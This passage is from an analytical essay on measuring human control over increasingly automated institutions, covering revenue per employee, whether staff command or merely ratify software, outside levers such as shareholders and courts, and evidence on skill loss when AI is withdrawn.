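| Public agency | Binding decisions, or the people they affect | Officials with the legal power to depart from the software's result | Officials may have the power but not the time |
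| Investment fund | Assets managed | People who can change what the fund buys or sells | A rise in share prices increases the total even if nobody decides anything |
| Software company | People who use the product | People who can change how it works | The product may matter far more to some users than to others |

Revenue is the easiest figure to find for a company and a reasonable measure of commercial scale, but it is a poor guide to how much human attention the work needs. A $100 million contract may need one decision, while $100 million of small loans needs thousands. Revenue is also useless for most agencies. Robodebt sent out as many notices in a week as officers had reviewed files in a year. If the department kept the same staff, its reach per decision-maker rose about 52-fold, but its accounts would not have shown this.

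The best figure for the number of decision-makers is the number of people who can change a decision. Institutions rarely publish it, so researchers usually use total staff, which includes receptionists and cooks. A count of managers is narrower but can leave out people who can change decisions. In Allegheny County, for example, the call workers didn't need a managerial title to change whether the county investigated a family.

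Reach per decision-maker can depend heavily on who is counted. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026 and about 5,300 employees, or $6.6 million per employee. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a company that seven co-founders would jointly own and that would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Dividing the same revenue by seven gives $5 billion per person, more than 700 times as much.

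Neither figure is right for every decision. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects most of the company's directors, so the founders' votes don't decide everything. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company largely as they wish, and says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many engineers can presumably also change how a product works without asking a founder.

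### Revenue per employee

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The rise since 2023 is larger. The company had revenue of $41 million that year, according to iProUP's *Anthropic supera a Apple y Meta con u$s6,6 millones de ingresos* (2026), and its headcount grew from 85 to 300, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. That is about $140,000 per employee based on the year-end headcount, well below what Amazon earns per employee today.

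| Company | Period | Revenue per employee | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | About $0.14 million | Company revenue, press report of headcount |
| Anthropic | Year to September 2025 | $1.4 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Year to September 2026 | $6.6 million | Company filing |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | About $5.1 million | Full-year revenue, approximate headcount |
| Nvidia | Year to July 2026 | $7.2 million | Includes two later quarters |
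| Meta | 2026 | $3.2–3.6 million | Press estimates |
| Apple | 2026 | $3.1 million | Press estimate |
| Amazon | 2026 | $0.5 million | Press estimate |
| McKesson, a drug distributor | Financial year 2026 | $9.7 million | Full-year revenue |
| Valero, an oil refiner | 2025 | $12.5 million | Full-year revenue |

These figures vary in reliability. Auditors check a listed American company's annual accounts, but they don't normally audit its quarterly results, and the headcount is not part of the financial statements. The lower of NVIDIA's two ratios uses the $215.9 billion in revenue that NVIDIA (2026) reported for its last full year. *Nvidia Generates $7.2 Million per Employee, Up 500% in 3 Years* (Duprey, 2026) gives the higher one. The two estimates for Meta come from iProUP and from *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), and the gap between them is a reason not to read much into small differences.

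When a company is growing quickly, its revenue per employee depends heavily on the period measured. Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months. That leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, or $3.2 million per employee. Annualised, that is $12.8 million, nearly twice the ratio for the twelve months ending on the same date. Investors often annualise recent revenue this way. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) did so when it estimated Anthropic's revenue at about $6 million per employee, based on a staff of 5,000.

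Accounting rules can also make similar companies report different revenue. Sacra, an investment research firm, explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, then treats the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only the part it keeps from certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, a developer using the first method reports $100 of revenue and one using the second reports $80, even if both have the same number of staff and do the same work.

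Profit per employee avoids some of these problems. Duprey points out that McKesson's and Valero's revenue includes the full price of the drugs and fuel they sell, although most of that money goes to buying those goods. McKesson has about as many employees as Nvidia and much more revenue, but it made about $115,000 of profit per employee, compared with Nvidia's $4.6 million.

For Anthropic, however, profit would be even more misleading than revenue. *Cada empleado de Anthropic genera 6,6 millones de beneficio* (Andrés, 2026) describes $6.6 million per employee as profit ("beneficio"), but the figure is revenue. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or almost $20 million per employee. Mowshowitz explains that the first-half loss arose because the company's shares became more valuable, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Such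 an accounting charge does not measure how far each employee's decisions reach.

### Two employees and 250,000 customers

Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online, has two employees, Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) reports that Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year, and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. Its 2025 sales were about $200 million per employee, thirty times Anthropic's ratio.

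AllMind's *Entrepreneur Builds Billion-Dollar GLP-1 Telehealth Company Alone* reports that the New York Times verified Medvi's financial figures. The $401 million figure is therefore better supported than a founder's claim, though it was not audited by the newspaper. The $1.8 billion in sales is a forecast, which nobody could verify when the story appeared in April. Moneywise reports that Medvi has since faced a growing number of allegations. Telecare Aware, a health technology site, credits Medvi with winning a bet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the first billion-dollar company that AI would build, but if the measure is sales, Medvi was only forecast to reach a billion dollars.

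Medvi had 250,000 customers, or 125,000 per employee, which is close to the automated insurer's reach. If the brothers each worked 1,800 hours a year and spent all of it on customers, they would have 52 seconds for each one. But the brothers don't decide who gets the drugs. Telecare Aware reports that two outside companies, OpenLoop Health and CareValidate, supply the doctors who prescribe them, along with the pharmacies, shipping and regulatory compliance.

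Suppose those companies used the equivalent of 50 full-time doctors for Medvi's customers. Each doctor would have 5,000 patients and about 22 minutes a year for each, so the prescribing decisions could involve real medical judgement even though Medvi employs no doctors. The brothers' reach would still be 125,000 customers each for decisions about prices, advertising and customer-service chatbots, so a single ratio for the whole company would not show how much these decisions differ from prescribing.

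### Why the ratio rises without AI

Outsourcing is the simplest reason. If the insurer in the first example had moved 400 of its 500 decision-makers to a contractor, its reach per decision-maker would have risen from 2,000 to 10,000, even though the same people would still be reading the same claims. Anthropic's ratio is higher for a similar reason. The company rents much of its computing from other companies, as iProUP points out, so many of the people who keep its computers running work for those companies. Amazon's ratio is low partly because many of its 1.5 million employees work in warehouses and delivery.

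Expensive equipment has the same effect. Oil refineries could process huge quantities of fuel with few workers long before modern AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.2 billion on staff. Some of its employees' apparent reach therefore comes from the machines it pays for, although the employees may still control what those machines do.

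Prices can change revenue without changing anyone's work. If the price of petrol doubled, Valero's revenue per employee would roughly double, even if its refineries produced no more fuel. Nvidia had a gross margin of 71% in its last full year, meaning it spent 29 cents supplying its products for every dollar of sales. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, so it has little need to cut prices. If it had sold the same chips at half the price, its revenue per employee would have halved.

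Nvidia's revenue per employee rose 5.8-fold in three years, and its management says that AI tools are making its engineers more productive. That may well be true, but we can't tell from Nvidia's margins or sales how much of the increase came from those tools. Andrés suggests that other technology companies are cutting staff because they want revenue per employee like Nvidia's. Cutting staff would raise a company's revenue per employee immediately, whether or not the remaining people could still make the decisions their colleagues used to make.

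### Telling command from ratification

If the insurer's remaining 20 people only approve what the software proposes, the insurer has no human decision-makers and the ratio is undefined. A researcher who counted job titles would still find 20 people and report a reach of 150,000 per decision-maker, the same as for an insurer where 20 people control the rules.

Measuring decision-makers per decision, rather than decisions per decision-maker, avoids dividing by zero when no human decides. The insurer had 500 decision-makers per million decisions before the automation and 6.7 afterwards, or zero if those people only ratify decisions. The researcher still needs evidence from inside the institution to know whether 6.7 or zero is correct.

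Comparing one firm with itself over several years is easier than comparing it with another company, because its industry and accounting methods usually stay much the same and so distort the result less. The researcher should count decisions, or adjust revenue for price changes, and should separate routine payments from disputed claims in case the mix has changed. The researcher should also count contractors by the hours they work, which their invoices may show.

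Suppose three insurers each issue 1 million decisions a year and have cut their own decision-makers from 500 to 100. All three would report the same fivefold rise in reach.

| | Contractors took over the reviews | A few people command the software | A few people ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, counting only the insurer's staff | 2,000 → 10,000 | 2,000 → 10,000 | 2,000 → 10,000 |
| Reach, including contractors | 2,000 → 2,000 | 2,000 → 10,000 | 2,000 → 10,000 |
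| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 60% → 60% | 60% → 10% | 60% → 10% |
| Rule changes requested by staff that take effect | 9 in 10 → 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 → 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 → 1 in 10 |

Counting the contractors identifies the first insurer, where the only change is who pays the reviewers. The planted errors show that people at the other two insurers no longer judge individual claims well. Only the record of rule changes distinguishes those two. Staff at one let the software handle claims but can still change its rules, while staff at the other have lost control over both the claims and the rules.

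Staff who expect a refusal may stop asking for rule changes, so a high success rate among the remaining requests could hide a loss of control. An auditor could check by asking staff to make a small, harmless change, such as raising the limit for automatic payments by $10 in one region. If later payments followed the new limit, that would show staff could change at least that rule.

Decision-makers who work for suppliers are harder to count. An engineer at a software company who sets the cut-off for fifty insurers has authority over decisions at all of them. Leaving her out would hide a human decision-maker, but adding her to every insurer's staff would count her fifty times. The researcher could list her separately and divide the decisions of all fifty insurers by the number of people who control the shared setting. The resulting reach per person would be far greater than the figure for any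 one insurer.

Anthropic's published figures support only a small part of such a comparison. Its revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold while its workforce was growing, so the increase did not come from cutting staff. But revenue per employee would have risen just as much whether its engineers had carefully reviewed Claude's code or approved it unread. Outsiders could tell the difference only if Anthropic published how many people, including contractors, can change what its models and agents do, and how many planted faults its reviewers catch each year.

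## Can people steer or stop an institution they no longer run?

People may still control an institution from outside after losing control of it from inside. An insurer's staff might approve every automated claim decision while its shareholders choose the directors, its customers decide whether to renew, and a court can order it to pay. If these outsiders can change what the insurer does, automation has shifted human control to them.

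Owners have long governed companies they do not manage. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means estimated that managers rather than owners controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They considered this a loss of control, because thousands of scattered shareholders could rarely act together. But shareholders sometimes do act together. In 2021, Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded larger investors to help it elect three new directors to the oil company's board, and it didn't need to know how to run a refinery to do so.

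An AI might be easier to govern than a chief executive. Owners can test software on 10,000 imaginary loans before they use it, which they can't do with a chief executive, and they can replace it without severance pay. This advantage is smaller when a task depends on something a human manager would know without being told. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, for a cup called a "tank", on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. An AI tool had reportedly produced the slogan, which many people thought mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. Some of the employees who approved the campaign had not opened the attachments. Customers had no say over the slogan and could influence the company only after the offence, when they boycotted it and its chief executive lost the job.

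### Controlling a flock without directing each sheep

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. They argue that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep.

This kind of control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working *control loop*, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and check the result. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. Finally, the people and systems they delegate to must have goals that fit well enough with their own.

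The capacity requirement comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who called it *requisite variety*. A controller needs a suitable response to each kind of disturbance that could push the system off course. A heating system, for example, must be powerful enough for a blizzard as well as a mild day. It must also react in time, and a stronger boiler wouldn't help if the thermostat took only one reading a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A powerful boiler may still leave the room cold if someone has set it never to run at full power.

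Suppose the automated lender's shareholders want it to stop refusing nearly everyone in the coastal town. They learn about the lender from an annual report, which may not mention the town. They decide at an annual meeting, and their main way to intervene is to replace the directors. If the lender retrains its model every month, it uses twelve versions between meetings. Replacing the directors won't help unless the new ones know how to change what the model does.

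The shareholders could repair this loop without reading any applications, by requiring monthly refusal figures for each town and a rule that pauses the model if refusals in any town pass a limit. They would then have more control over the town's loans than the credit committee has when it signs 600 decisions in an hour.

Control is still not easy to keep under this account. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it "reliably", so two observers could disagree about whether the shareholders are in control. People must also be able to change their goals, so citizens would not control an automated state that kept them healthy and rich but ignored their wish for different priorities.

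### When an institution no longer needs people

Some outside levers work because the institution needs something from the people who use them. Others work because somebody will enforce a rule.

| Who acts | What they can do | What gives them power | If the institution needs no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike, resign or refuse an order | Its need for their labour | They lose this power |
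| Customers | Buy elsewhere | Its need for their money, and a real alternative | They lose this power |
| Taxpayers | Demand something in return for tax | The state's need for revenue | They lose most of this power |
| Owners | Replace directors, sell or close the firm | Property and company law | They keep it while officials enforce the law |
| Voters | Elect a government that changes the law | Fair elections and officials who obey the result | They keep it on the same condition |
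| People who sue | Obtain a court order | A right to sue, and enforcement | They keep it on the same condition |

Customers can lose their power over a firm long before it stops needing customers. A threat to leave works only if the firm wants the person to stay, so it is useless to an applicant whom a lender has already refused. Going elsewhere may not help if the next firm relies on the same AI supplier. According to Chin and colleagues, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in late 2025. A lender could also stop serving humans and lend only to companies that AI agents run.

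Courts could still act against that lender. Even a firm with no staff and no human customers needs electricity, servers and a bank account, and a judge can order its bank to freeze the account. A single automated firm is therefore less independent than it looks, as long as the state works and the firm can't move its assets abroad.

The harder case is when the state itself no longer needs people to do its work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a country where AI systems do much of the work of administration, security and justice. Owners' rights, elections and court orders would weaken together there, because all three depend on officials to carry them out, and the government would have less need of the clerks and police officers who now enforce rulings against it.

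*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to one that depends on oil revenue, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The Saudi government spends heavily on its citizens, so the paper is wrong to say that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. But Saudis have little say over their government, so the comparison still works as a warning about control. Norway, an encouraging exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters still change its governments. This suggests that timing matters, and supports the paper's case for acting early.

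Acting early is difficult because making law is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its human-oversight duties for credit scoring will not apply until December 2027. A model retrained monthly would go through about 80 versions in that time. Legislators can keep up only if they write rules that apply to every version and give a regulator the power to act between elections.

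### What it takes to stop

If outsiders can't get an institution to change course, they may want to stop it. To do that, they need the legal right, the technical means, the ability to withstand the consequences, and people who can take over its work.

The legal right is the easiest to write down. Under Delaware's draft law, the owner of an AI-run company could dissolve it at any time. But people with the right to stop software may not know how. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Its staff had the right to stop the software but didn't know what was causing the problem. One attempted fix, removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, made things worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

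Stopping can also do an institution more harm than it can bear. The automated lender receives 600 applications a week, and its committee can properly read 60. If the lender switched off its model and took 13 weeks to hire and train more people, it would build up a backlog of about 7,000 applications. Ten committees could only keep up with new applications, and fifteen would take another 23 weeks to clear the backlog. By then, many applicants would have gone to a rival.

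An institution can become harder to stop simply by becoming more useful. When a public agency's system is shut down, the harm falls on people who cannot go elsewhere. A judge might hesitate to switch off an unlawful benefits system if nobody would receive any money the following week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that livelihoods could come to depend on automated processes that people can no longer easily undo.

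The last requirement is skill. For more than a decade, a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees used specialised software to account for fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value with age. In 2015, it switched to a general accounting system that did not automate this work, so its accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) found that the accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex tasks. The study relied on what 16 people reported and had no test of skills from before the automation, so it can't show how much the accountants had forgotten.

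In a later case study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, the same team (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) found that relying on automation makes both workers and their organisation complacent. Workers pay less attention to the process, do less to maintain their skills, and check the results less carefully. Because the software keeps producing answers, workers and managers may not notice that these skills are eroding until they are gone.

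A company can sometimes hire people with the skills it has lost. Klarna, a payments company, introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 people and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human staff. Klarna reduced its workforce, but service on unusual cases got much worse. The chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company started hiring again.

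Chin and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and taking some back when it does worse than the people it replaced. But Klarna could reverse its decision partly because customer-service workers were still available to hire. If every company had automated the same work for ten years, each might be counting on hiring experienced staff who were no longer available.

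### Do people forget how to do the work?

The best-known measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

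The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

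The doctors may not have lost any skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed before and after, and that the statistical adjustments may not have fully corrected for this. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

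*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors. The trial followed them before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
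| When they worked without AI | On some days, while still using it on others | After they had stopped using it |
| What the researchers counted | Patients with at least one adenoma | Patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Inexperienced 31.9%, experienced 28.3% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | Inexperienced 36.3%, experienced 27.2% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as six percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on the system, because it didn't help them. Their detection rate was 26.7% while they used it.

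The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI, at 39.5%, but after it was removed their results were not significantly better than before they had it. The AI seems to have helped them without teaching them much, though this is uncertain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. People who learned a job with AI may be a bigger problem for an institution than experts who forget how to do it alone, since the experts once knew how.

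Randomised trials provide stronger evidence that AI can weaken unaided performance, at least briefly. Chin and colleagues cite three in which participants used an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. But the participants were doing school exercises, not jobs they had practised for decades. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

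### Switching the AI off to find out

An institution can measure its ability to recover by running one unit without AI for a set period. Suppose a benefits office has ten caseworkers who decide 1,000 claims a week with AI. For six weeks, they work without it while experts recheck a random sample of their decisions. The figures below are invented.

| | With AI | Week 1 without | Week 3 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
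| Claims decided | 1,000 | 150 | 300 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions | 2% | 9% | 5% | 3% |

By the sixth week, the caseworkers make almost as few errors as they did with AI, so most of their skill has come back. But each person decides only 40 claims a week, so the agency would need 25 caseworkers instead of ten. If the error rate had stayed at 9%, the agency would also have needed someone to teach the caseworkers.

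The test should include people who joined after the AI arrived, because a team of veterans could make the whole agency look better prepared than it is. It should also block chatbots on personal phones. The AI could keep running where the caseworkers can't see its answers, so the agency can compare its answers with theirs and catch serious mistakes before they harm anyone. Other offices would have to take the claims that the unit can't handle. The caseworkers should also have to change a decision rule, because people who can process claims may not know how to revise the policy behind them.

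Alternating days with and without AI, as the Polish centres did, is cheaper and provides regular measurements. It can't test a long shutdown, though, because the staff get the AI back before a backlog builds up.

Aviation has the most experience with this kind of testing. Airline pilots regularly practise for automation failures in simulators. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying remained mostly sound, but many had trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A drill should therefore test whether people notice problems, as well as whether they can do the routine work.

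Banks also have to prepare for losing their technology. Since January 2025, EU law has required them to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have tested plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions. But a bank could meet the exit requirement by moving its lending decisions from one company's AI to another's, without any person learning to make those decisions.

Some public services have been forced to work without their computers. In May 2021, Ireland's health service shut down all its IT systems after a ransomware attack, and hospital staff went back to pen and paper. Restoring the systems took about four months. Doctors still knew how to diagnose patients, but they had lost access to records and test results. An agency that wants to be able to work without AI must therefore make sure its staff can still get the information the AI uses.

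Moon and Boudreaux, whose RAND model covers decisive coalitions, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, organisations would need to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate together. Moon and Boudreaux do not specify a drill or a passing score, but an institution could set its own, such as deciding every urgent claim within a week and returning to its normal error rate within a month.

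Passing the test would show that people could take the work back, but not that anyone would order them to. The ministers in charge of Robodebt could have ended income averaging at any time, but they kept it for years. A manager whose bonus depends on output also has a reason to leave the software running. A good result could even make executives more comfortable automating further.

An institution can reduce this problem by deciding in advance when people will take over. For example, a lender could agree with its regulator that people will decide all applications if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors for two months in a row. The regulator would still have to enforce the agreement when the lender asked for more time. A lender that switched to human review alone would lose applicants to faster rivals, so the regulator would probably have to impose the same condition on all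 lenders.
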